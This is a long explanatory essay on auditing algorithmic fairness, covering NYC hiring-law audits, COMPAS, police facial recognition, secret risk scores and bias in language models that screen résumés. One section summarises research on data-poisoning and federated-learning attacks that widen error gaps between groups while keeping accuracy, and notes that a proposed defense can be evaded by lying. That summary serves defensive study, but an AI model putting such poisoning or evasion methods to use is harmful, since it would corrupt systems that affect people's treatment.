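A tool that picks applicants by lottery would therefore tend to do well. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found a similar case, a published audit in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores produce similar rates for every large group, whatever the real tool does.

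The impact ratio at the median can also differ greatly from the ratio at an employer's own cut-off. Suppose that, out of 500 men and 500 women, 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 240/260, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 65 of them are men, the ratio is 35/65, or 0.54. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores for this reason.

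The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under other discrimination laws.

### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first months of the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

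These figures do not measure how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study calls this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

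The published results may also be unusually favorable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. An employer has a reason to withhold a bad result, because the fine for not posting is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a low published ratio could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.

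Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386, or 2.3%, because one report can contain dozens of ratios. The earlier sample had about 30 per report. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would include at least one low ratio. A single low ratio in a long table is therefore weak evidence against a tool, and a count of low ratios means little without the number of comparisons.

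Some reports drew conclusions that their data didn't support. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" various standards, even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

### Small samples

The city's rules do not require a margin of error, though many impact ratios are very uncertain. Suppose a tool selects 20 of 50 women and 25 of 50 men. The ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, exactly at the four-fifths mark. A standard 95% interval uses the logarithm of the ratio:

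ln(0.80) ± 1.96 × √(1/20 − 1/50 + 1/25 − 1/50) = −0.223 ± 0.438.

Converting back gives a range of 0.52 to 1.24. The data are compatible with a tool that selects women about half as often as men, and with one that selects them about a quarter more often. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the range is 0.70 to 0.92, which establishes a disparity but not whether the ratio is above or below 0.8.

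When the estimate is this uncertain, the verdict depends on what the auditor has to prove. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a system as fair if zero lies inside the confidence interval for each group's disparity. If we apply that standard to the difference between the two selection rates, the tool passes, because the estimate is −10 points and the interval runs from about −29 to +9. A smaller sample would widen the interval and make passing easier.

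An auditor could instead require the whole interval for the impact ratio to be above 0.8, which puts the burden on the employer. Even a tool that selected exactly half of each group would need about 155 people per group to pass, so many small employers could not meet this standard however good their tools were.

It seems better to allow a third verdict, "unresolved", which *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends when a group's sample is too small to certify a disparity. In one of the paper's simulations, the test detected a planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and about 95% when it had 120. For very small groups, the paper suggests looking at other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how staff apply its output.

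Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates when this happens. The city's own example of a scoring audit includes groups of four people. If half of all applicants score below the median, there is a 1 in 16 chance (6.25%) that all four members of such a group will do so by luck. Even that result, the worst possible for the group, would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

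The city lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This threshold uses the wrong quantity, because uncertainty depends mainly on the number of people in a group, not its share of the sample. Auditors can omit a 1% group in a sample of 100,000, even though its 1,000 members are enough for a fairly precise estimate, but they can't use the rule to omit a 3% group in a sample of 500, which has only 15 members. Employers in the *Null Compliance* sample omitted 20% of impact ratios under this rule, mostly for Indigenous groups.

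### Applicants with no recorded group

An auditor can compare groups only if someone has recorded who belongs to them. In Gerchick and colleagues' sample, 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The city requires auditors to state how many people they left out for this reason, so readers can calculate how much the missing data could affect the results.

Take a group with a known number of applicants, and suppose that everyone whose group is missing belongs to it. The group's true selection rate must then lie between

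selected / (known + missing) and (selected + missing) / (known + missing).

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected everyone with missing data, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. In the city's selection example, 250 people, about 9% of the total, have no recorded sex or race. If all of them are counted as Black, the selection rate for Black applicants is between 170/640 (27%) and 420/640 (66%). Dividing by the white selection rate gives an impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27, compared with the reported 0.84.

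Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check in this way might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they are spread across groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure falls to 28%. In the city's example, this assumption adds about 38 Black applicants and gives a range of 0.77 to 0.94. Even a fairly small amount of missing data can therefore leave it unclear whether a tool meets the four-fifths rule.

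Auditors sometimes fill such gaps by estimating race from names and addresses. Wrong labels mix the groups together, which usually makes a disparity look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have selection rates of 50% and 40%, and 20% of the labels in each are wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated to selection, the measured rates are 48% and 42%, and the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Mistakes related to selection can raise or lower the ratio. For example, an estimate based on addresses may mislabel Black applicants who live in mostly white neighborhoods, and a hiring tool may treat those applicants differently from other Black applicants.

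Asking everyone for their race and sex would solve the measurement problem but create a sensitive database, and applicants may reasonably worry about how an employer will use it. One technical compromise is differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that they reveal little about any one person. Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026) note in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* that this noise also makes unfairness harder to assess. Noise of about 10 hardly affects a count of 2,000 selected applicants, but it could turn a count of 20 into 10 or 30. Protecting privacy this way therefore loses the most information about small groups, whose members are often the easiest to identify.

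Vologdin and colleagues designed measures that are less affected by the noise. One estimates how strongly group and outcome depend on each other, and another is based on how many records would have to change to remove the dependence. On five real datasets, the noisy versions stayed close to the exact ones. These measures can help an auditor compare datasets or criteria, but they do not replace a group's actual selection rate.

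### Tools that pass when auditors combine jobs

Local Law 144 lets auditors pool data from many employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. Readers of a pooled audit often can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

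Pooling can also conceal disparities that go in opposite directions. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. A tool recommends 70 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for the finance job. Overall, the tool recommends 50% of each group, but the impact ratio for Black applicants to the finance job is 0.6.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor pymetrics screened all of them between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a model used their play to decide whether to recommend them. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had combined all positions and found no difference large enough to prompt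 scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they combined positions, but a different one when they examined each position separately.

| Group | Share recommended, all positions | Impact ratio, all positions | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

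A position counted as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for testing many positions. Chance would not explain why adverse impact affected Black applicants so much more often than white applicants. The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most favored group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

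The study also found that the same people tended to be rejected across jobs. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation at all, more than expected if the decisions were independent. To check whether these applicants had simply applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers ran the games data of 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But if applicants stayed within jobs connected to the ones they had chosen, they would need about 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. This pattern would not show up in an impact ratio, because the people affected need not share a race or sex.

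These results are limited because about 60% of applicants had not reported their race and the data come from one vendor with an unusual method. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so although they could show that the models departed from independence in many positions, they could not show whether the models made more mistakes about Black applicants or whether a fairer model would have worked as well.

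They recommend that auditors calculate impact ratios for each position, as federal guidelines do, and point out that the city's worked example appears to combine all positions. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana says that the legal exposure lies with the hiring firm, not the vendor. Yet an employer that relies on a vendor's pooled audit may not know the impact ratio for its own jobs. Separating positions makes the samples smaller, so more results will be inconclusive.

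### What a fairness claim would have to state

Readers of an audit need to know more than whether the system passed. *Fair by design* (2024) explains that assurance means justifying confidence in a claim about a system through argument and evidence. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) adds that a test result supports a claim of fairness only through a further premise, the warrant, which explains why the result is relevant to the claim. For example, "the impact ratio is 0.9" is evidence, and "the tool is fair" is a claim. The missing warrant is that equal selection rates are what fairness requires for this job, which is a moral judgment that no test can supply.

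Because the definitions conflict, an honest claim must also state which criteria the system fails. A claim about COMPAS, based on the corrected data, might read as follows.

- **Scope:** Black and white defendants in Broward County before trial, with scores of 5 or more counted as higher risk and any new arrest within two years as the outcome.
- **Criterion:** equal PPV.
- **Reason for the criterion:** judges act on the score, so a higher score should mean the same thing for both groups.
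- **Tolerance, set before testing:** 5 percentage points.
- **Result:** a gap of 6 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 10.
- **Criteria known to fail:** the FPR is 21 points higher for Black defendants, the FNR is 21 points higher for white defendants, and the share flagged is about 25 points higher for Black defendants.

In this form, the claim that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity, Northpointe's preferred criterion, is not established because the estimate exceeds the tolerance. Even on the original data, the interval extended beyond it. Readers who think false positives matter more can find the relevant figure without a new investigation.

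An audit can't list every fairness criterion a model fails, because no finite set of tests covers every difference between groups. But it can test the criteria that affected people are most likely to care about.

### Who chose the objective?

Even a complete claim of this kind takes the system's purpose as given. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn of "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, passes an audit and returns to the public with the audit's authority. They accept that existing audits are necessary but would add four questions:

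1. Who defined the problem, and which alternatives did they consider?
2. Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
3. Who receives the benefits, and who bears the errors and the costs of correcting them?
4. Who can contest a decision and get it changed?

For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model was therefore trained to identify people who resemble existing staff. An impact ratio of 1.0 would not show that this resemblance is a good reason to hire someone, or that the pymetrics games measure anything the job requires.

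Defenders of narrow tests can reply that regulators can enforce them. Two inspectors will agree on whether an employer posted an impact ratio, but probably not on whether the right people chose the objective. The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement gives this reply some support. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The staff could identify these potential violations because the law's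 requirements were specific.

But the same audit shows that an enforceable test may still go unenforced. DCWP relied mostly on complaints, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding violations without complaints. New York City's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how these tools affect employees.

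Part of the broader inquiry can be made just as specific, which brings the two positions closer together. A law could require the company to name the outcome its system predicts, explain why that outcome stands in for the real goal, and list the alternatives it tested. An inspector could check that this statement exists and matches the system. Under such a law, the maker of the health-care algorithm would have had to write down that it was using cost to represent need, where a doctor or patient could see it and object.

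Regulators have sometimes intervened directly in a system's objective. American Airlines built Sabre, an early computer system for booking flights, and made its own seats more prominent than its competitors'. As Guillaud recounts, rival airlines demanded an audit, and regulators eventually banned the bias and required the calculation method to be public. The rivals had the money and motive to press their case, which rejected job applicants usually lack.

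## How do bias and opacity become security concerns?

Someone may tamper with a system after it has been audited. Security reviews are meant to deal with tampering, and they conventionally have three goals. Confidentiality means only authorized people can see the data, integrity means nobody has improperly altered the data or the system, and availability means the system works when people need it. If Northpointe kept defendants' answers private, calculated every COMPAS score as designed and never had an outage, COMPAS would pass a conventional review, even though its false positive rate would still be nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

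A reviewer who treats this kind of harm as a risk also considers how likely it is and how much damage it would do, including to people outside the organization. Someone must then take responsibility for the risk, decide how much of it is acceptable, and monitor it. Because the definitions of fairness conflict, the reviewer has to name a specific harm, such as police investigating innocent people in one group more often than in another, and then track the error rate that measures it.

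### Unequal errors in security tools

Security tools sort people or events into threats and non-threats, so they produce false positives and false negatives. If a bank's fraud filter produces more false positives for one group, the bank declines more of that group's legitimate payments. If it produces more false negatives, thieves can steal from the group more easily. A bank that tracks only the total amount of fraud it stops won't notice either problem.

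UK police compare photos of unknown people with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the database's algorithm, made by the company Cognitec, using photos of 401 people and about 180,000 custody photos. The algorithm reports a match only when the similarity between two faces exceeds a threshold. In the table, a false match means the search returned someone even though the person was not in the database. A miss means the person was in the database but did not appear in the top two results.

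| Threshold | Error | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | False match | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.80 | Miss | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.85 | False match | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | Miss | 0.8% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 0.90 | False match | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | Miss | 2.1% | 13.1% | 8.7% |

At the lowest of these thresholds, false matches were about 100 times as common in searches for Asian people as in searches for white people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The highest threshold eliminates false matches but misses more people, especially Black people. Police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, so a group with more misses gets less help.

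The middle threshold comes close to equalizing both error rates, which COMPAS could not do without giving up similar predictive values. Matching good photos is much easier than predicting crime, so the definitions conflict less, but the photos used in practice are often worse.

Small differences in false match rates can also have large effects when most searches are for people who are not in the database. Suppose police use the 0.80 threshold and one search in ten is for someone in the database. In 1,000 searches for Black people, the algorithm would find about 99 of the 100 who are in the database and return a false match for about 50 of the other 900. A third of these matches would be wrong, compared with about 0.4% of matches for white people.

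This harm falls on people whose custody photos come up by mistake. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that Black women would make up 9% of false top matches at a threshold of 0.70, though they made up about 1% of arrests. The estimate assumes that the people police searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as those they arrested.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also tests these systems, and its *FRTE Demographics* attributes false negatives largely to poor photography, such as underexposed images of people with dark skin. False positives occur even with excellent photos, for example because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups. Better cameras would therefore reduce false negatives but might do little about false positives.

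A newer UK test shows how much an equitability rating can depend on the threshold and the sample. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) rated a system for scanning crowds as equitable at thresholds of 55 and 63, but not at 50. At 55, only three of the test subjects triggered a false alert, even with a watchlist ten times as large as the larger one it used for the rating. None of the three was white, but three people are too few to establish a difference between groups. The rating at that threshold is therefore weak evidence that the groups face equal risks.

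Human checks do not reliably catch the errors. In November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead that needed further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking, even though she was eight months pregnant and the suspect on video was not.

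### Attacks that widen the gap

Someone can also deliberately cause unequal errors by corrupting a model's training data, which is called data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) was an early demonstration of attacks that target differences between groups. These attacks are a breach of integrity, but a developer who checks only accuracy may not notice them. Suppose a model makes 200 errors in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If an attack changes this to 100 errors in one group and 300 in the other, overall accuracy is still 80%.

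In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) compared several attacks on three datasets, including COMPAS, with gender as the protected attribute. They trained four standard types of model with and without corrupted records, then measured the change in accuracy and in equalized odds. They measured equalized odds as the larger of two gaps between groups, the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates.

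In the most striking case, an older attack widened the gap between men and women by 34 percentage points in a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, while lowering accuracy by only 0.3 points. The same attack slightly reduced the gap in a decision tree model. Chan and Tong's own attack widened the gap in the logistic regression by 77 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 28 points, which a developer would probably notice. The attacker in these comparisons could also add as many records as the original dataset contained, which few real attackers could do.

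A model may be easier to attack when several organizations train it together. In federated learning, several banks can keep their customers' records private and send only model updates to a central server, which combines them. Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, found that a single malicious participant could increase measured bias by up to 90% while the shared model stayed accurate.

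Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, propose a defense that gives less influence to participants with less fair models. Let F be the gap in true positive rates that a participant reports for its own model, and let η be a number slightly above 1. The participant's share of influence is

(η − F) / (sum of η − F over all participants).

With η = 1.01 and three participants reporting gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22, the participant with the 0.85 gap has 9% of the influence instead of a third. In tests on Taiwanese credit data, the method reduced an attacker's influence by 41% to 54% compared with a control that ignored the size of each participant's dataset.

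The defense depends on participants reporting their gaps honestly, so an attacker can evade it by lying. It also provides no protection when the honest participants' models are already unfair. And because it uses only true positive rates, an attacker could widen the gap in false positive rates without losing influence. A developer would do better to keep a test set that participants cannot alter and compare several group error rates on it before and after each round of training.

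### Trade secrecy and State v. Loomis

Accidental bias and deliberate attacks are harder to detect when outsiders cannot examine a system. The leading American ruling on secret risk scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the assessment when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check a score whose formula was a trade secret.

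The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could see the scores, check the listed answers about his record (such as 12 previous arrests) and present other information to show that the scores were wrong. But it barred judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and from treating a score as the deciding factor in whether someone can be safely supervised in the community. Reports to judges must warn that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders, and that it needs regular updating. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

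Under these safeguards, Loomis could check that he had 12 arrests but not whether the formula gave them a sensible weight. A warning about secrecy gives a judge a reason to be cautious but does not help the judge tell whether a particular score is too high or too low.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, show how secrecy can also mislead researchers. Northpointe's documentation describes a formula in which the raw score falls at a constant rate with age. Under that formula, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, but in the Broward County data they form a curve. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica's regression wrongly assumed a straight line, and that COMPAS may not depend on race once the curve is accounted for. They cannot confirm this without the formula. Their criticism does not affect ProPublica's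 false positive rates, which require only scores and outcomes.

Explanations are only a partial remedy. Some researchers have tried to explain COMPAS by building models that imitate its scores. Rudin and colleagues warn that these models lack many of the questionnaire answers, so they may attribute the effect of a missing answer to age if the two are correlated. Even an accurate explanation of one defendant's score would not show how often COMPAS wrongly flags people in the same group. Researchers have also found that whoever controls an auditor's access to a system can mislead the auditor.

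Rudin and colleagues argue that transparency should come before other forms of fairness, since simple models based on age and past crimes predict reoffending about as well as complicated ones. This is a strong argument against buying a secret model, but publishing a formula does not equalize the model's error rates. In their analysis, a model that used only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

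A system's settings can also be secret. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias in the police database was known for over a year before the government acknowledged it. Police forces had successfully argued against a measure that reduced the bias, because it produced fewer potential suspects. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said that nobody had told it about the bias despite regular contact with the government and police.

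The government has bought a replacement algorithm with settings at which results do not vary significantly between groups, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) whether police had to use those settings and how many people they had arrested after a false match. In November, the government announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

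### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The scandal that Amsterdam wanted to avoid repeating with Smart Check involved both bias and secrecy. From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a model to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks, and the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A civil servant reviewed the claims with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the reviewer received no information about why a claim had scored high.

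Under the strict rules then in force, a flagged parent who had made a small mistake might have to repay the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Parents who asked for their files received pages with much of the text blacked out, so they could not tell what they had supposedly done wrong.

In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The authority found that in May 2018 the administration still held dual-nationality records on about 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted in 2014. The government had resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and more than 60,000 parents later applied for compensation.

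The model caused only part of this harm. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and the repayment rules would have been harsh even if the model had selected claims fairly. The authority also did not have to choose between error rates and predictive values, because using nationality in this way was unlawful whatever the statistics showed. Secrecy let the practice continue for years, because parents could contest individual decisions but could not see that the system treated non-Dutch applicants as a higher risk.

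### Access and records that would help

An organization could make such problems much easier to find by keeping a few records:

- the version and threshold in use on each date, who changed them and why;
- the source of each batch of training data, with group error rates before and after retraining;
- each flag that led to action, and whether it proved correct.

The last record would have let the Home Office answer the committee's question about arrests. It would not show which cases the system should have flagged but didn't, so an organization would also need to test a random sample of unflagged cases.

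Outside examiners also need to run their own test cases on the version in use, and to see the formula if there is reason to doubt it. Trade secrecy need not prevent this. In *United States v. Ellis*, a court ordered a company to disclose the code of its DNA analysis software to the defense.

Agencies may object to disclosure because criminals could use information about a fraud filter to evade it. This risk is a good reason not to publish the exact inputs and thresholds, but it doesn't justify withholding them from an independent examiner or hiding group error rates, which would be of little use to someone trying to avoid a flag.

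### Where NIST and ISO place bias

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide that divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organizations using it identify possible harms when they map a system's context, then evaluate those harms when they measure. A company can also have its management of AI certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

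| Document | Status | Where bias appears | Where security appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Its own measurement task | A separate task |
| NIST generative AI profile | Voluntary companion | One of twelve risk categories | Another category |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Draft companion | Not a main focus | The main subject |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | A possible objective, and relevant to the required impact assessment | Another possible objective |
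| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Technical report | The main subject | Not the main subject |

None of these documents specifies which definition of fairness to use. MEASURE 2.11 in NIST's framework calls on organizations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but sets no metric or tolerance. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess a system's effects on individuals, groups and society, but also lets them choose the metric. ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes demographic parity, equalized odds, equality of opportunity and predictive equality without ranking them.

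NIST's approach may change. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove some of its language, but MEASURE 2.11 was still in it in March 2026, according to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026). The generative AI profile lists bias under "Harmful Bias and Homogenization", as FINOS's *NIST AI 600-1* shows. NIST is also adapting its catalog of security controls to AI, according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*.

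There is a reasonable case for keeping fairness out of security reviews. Security specialists know how to find attackers and weak points, but this does not qualify them to decide whether false positives matter more than predictive value. They also tend to keep their findings confidential to avoid helping attackers, whereas people affected by a fairness choice need to see it to contest it. If "security" covers every way a system can do harm, reviewers may also have less time for intrusions that nobody else is looking for.

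Separating fairness from security completely would be a mistake, because a fraud filter that misses more thefts from one group has a security flaw, and poisoned training data is a security breach even when overall accuracy holds. It would be sensible for accountable officials to choose the metrics and tolerances in public, and for security staff to test each group's error rates against them and investigate sudden changes. Security staff should also have to report any threshold change that breaches a tolerance. In the UK, this rule would have made public the police forces' objections to the less biased setting.

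## Do language models face the same conflicts?

COMPAS predicts one outcome for one kind of person. A large language model (LLM) learns from vast amounts of text how to respond to new text, and people use the same model to draft cover letters, explain medical results and screen job applicants. The impossibility theorems apply unchanged when the model sorts applicants into yes and no, but when it writes a letter, there is often no correct answer to compare the letter with.

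### Group criteria for written answers

An auditor first has to decide whose group membership to consider. A model that writes letters of recommendation could do worse for some groups of users who ask for letters, or for some groups of people the letters describe.

Independence is the easiest criterion to apply to language models. The auditor chooses a measurable feature of the text, such as its length or how often the model refuses a request, and compares it across groups. The result depends heavily on which feature the auditor chooses. For example, letters about men and women could be equally long but call the men brilliant and the women helpful.

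Separation also requires an outcome. The auditor can check separation for questions with a correct answer, for example by testing whether the model gets tax questions wrong equally often for users who write in different dialects. A request for a fairy tale has no correct answer, so there is no error rate to compare.

Testing for sufficiency requires many people who received the same prediction and whose outcomes can be compared. If a model estimates loan applicants' chances of repaying, an auditor can take everyone who received an estimate of 80% and compare repayment rates across demographic groups. If a language model writes a thousand different cover letters, the auditor has no shared prediction by which to group people and no common outcome to compare.

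### The argument against fair general-purpose models

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a general-purpose model cannot satisfy even one of the standard definitions of fairness across all its uses. This is a stronger claim than those of the earlier theorems.

Fairness through unawareness fails because text is full of clues about people, and deleting those clues can destroy its meaning. In an example from Anthis and colleagues, Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. If a developer replaces "Portugal" with "a country", readers can no longer guess that she went to Brazil. The same model may also serve different tasks. A lender may want it to ignore gender, but a doctor may need it to consider gender. Anthis and colleagues know of no reliable way to remove an attribute for one task and keep it for the rest.

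Group criteria fail because a language model has no target population. Broward County could test COMPAS on its own defendants, but a language model has users everywhere. A model that recommends every job applicant with a degree satisfies demographic parity in a city where both groups hold degrees at the same rate, and violates it in a city where they don't. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population to which someone might apply it. For every task, individual fairness would need a suitable measure of similarity, and counterfactual fairness would need a causal model.

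Developers also combine models, and the combined system can be unfair even if each model is fair on its own. Suppose two screening tools each recommend half of the men and half of the women, and an employer interviews only the people both tools recommend. If the tools choose the same men but different women, half of the men get interviews and none of the women do.

Other fairness criteria become trivial to satisfy. For example, a search engine can try to give comparable websites equal exposure. If a language model explains how to roast coffee using what it learned from those sites, but doesn't send users to them, it meets this criterion by giving every site zero exposure.

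Much of this shows that fairness is difficult rather than impossible. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically, and that new definitions designed for general-purpose systems might avoid the problems. Nobody can certify a spreadsheet as fair for every use either. Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model brings learned associations about groups to each task, so its developer has more responsibility, but an employer can still test it on one job with a known pool of applicants.

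Anthis and colleagues recommend such tests, tied to particular uses, and want developers to share data on how people use their models. *HALF* (2025) combines 12 datasets meant to reflect realistic uses. It gives uses where bias could do severe harm three times as much weight as mild cases, such as news summaries. These weights are a moral judgment, but readers can see them. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) would place duties on companies instead of enforcing a particular fairness result. Developers would study how their design choices affect fairness and disclose whom their models serve. Companies that deploy the models would run their own tests and disclose how they personalize answers.

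### Language models that screen résumés

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to give fictitious applicants a phone interview for real entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. For 13 of the models, the researchers also compared men with women. The table shows the gaps in callback rates for five of them, in percentage points.

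| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.1 | +0.1 |

No model from 2024 or later significantly favored white or male applicants. The largest gaps in the other direction were 3.0 points in favor of Black applicants (Llama-3.1-8B) and 5.8 points in favor of women (Claude 3 Haiku). Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, perhaps due to changes in how developers train models to behave. The newer results are consistent across eight companies, but only one model represents the older generation, and all the results come from one prompt.

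An average gap can also hide how often a name changes the decision. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Roughly 2,180 of these favored the Black applicant and 1,460 the white one, so most of the differences canceled out in the average. All 3,643 would violate individual fairness.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a gap in the opposite direction in salary estimates. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences by race were less consistent.

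Besides names, the male and female versions differed in phrases that an employer might consider relevant to pay, such as "technical lead" in the male versions and "people manager" in the female ones. When the researchers separated these cues on 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

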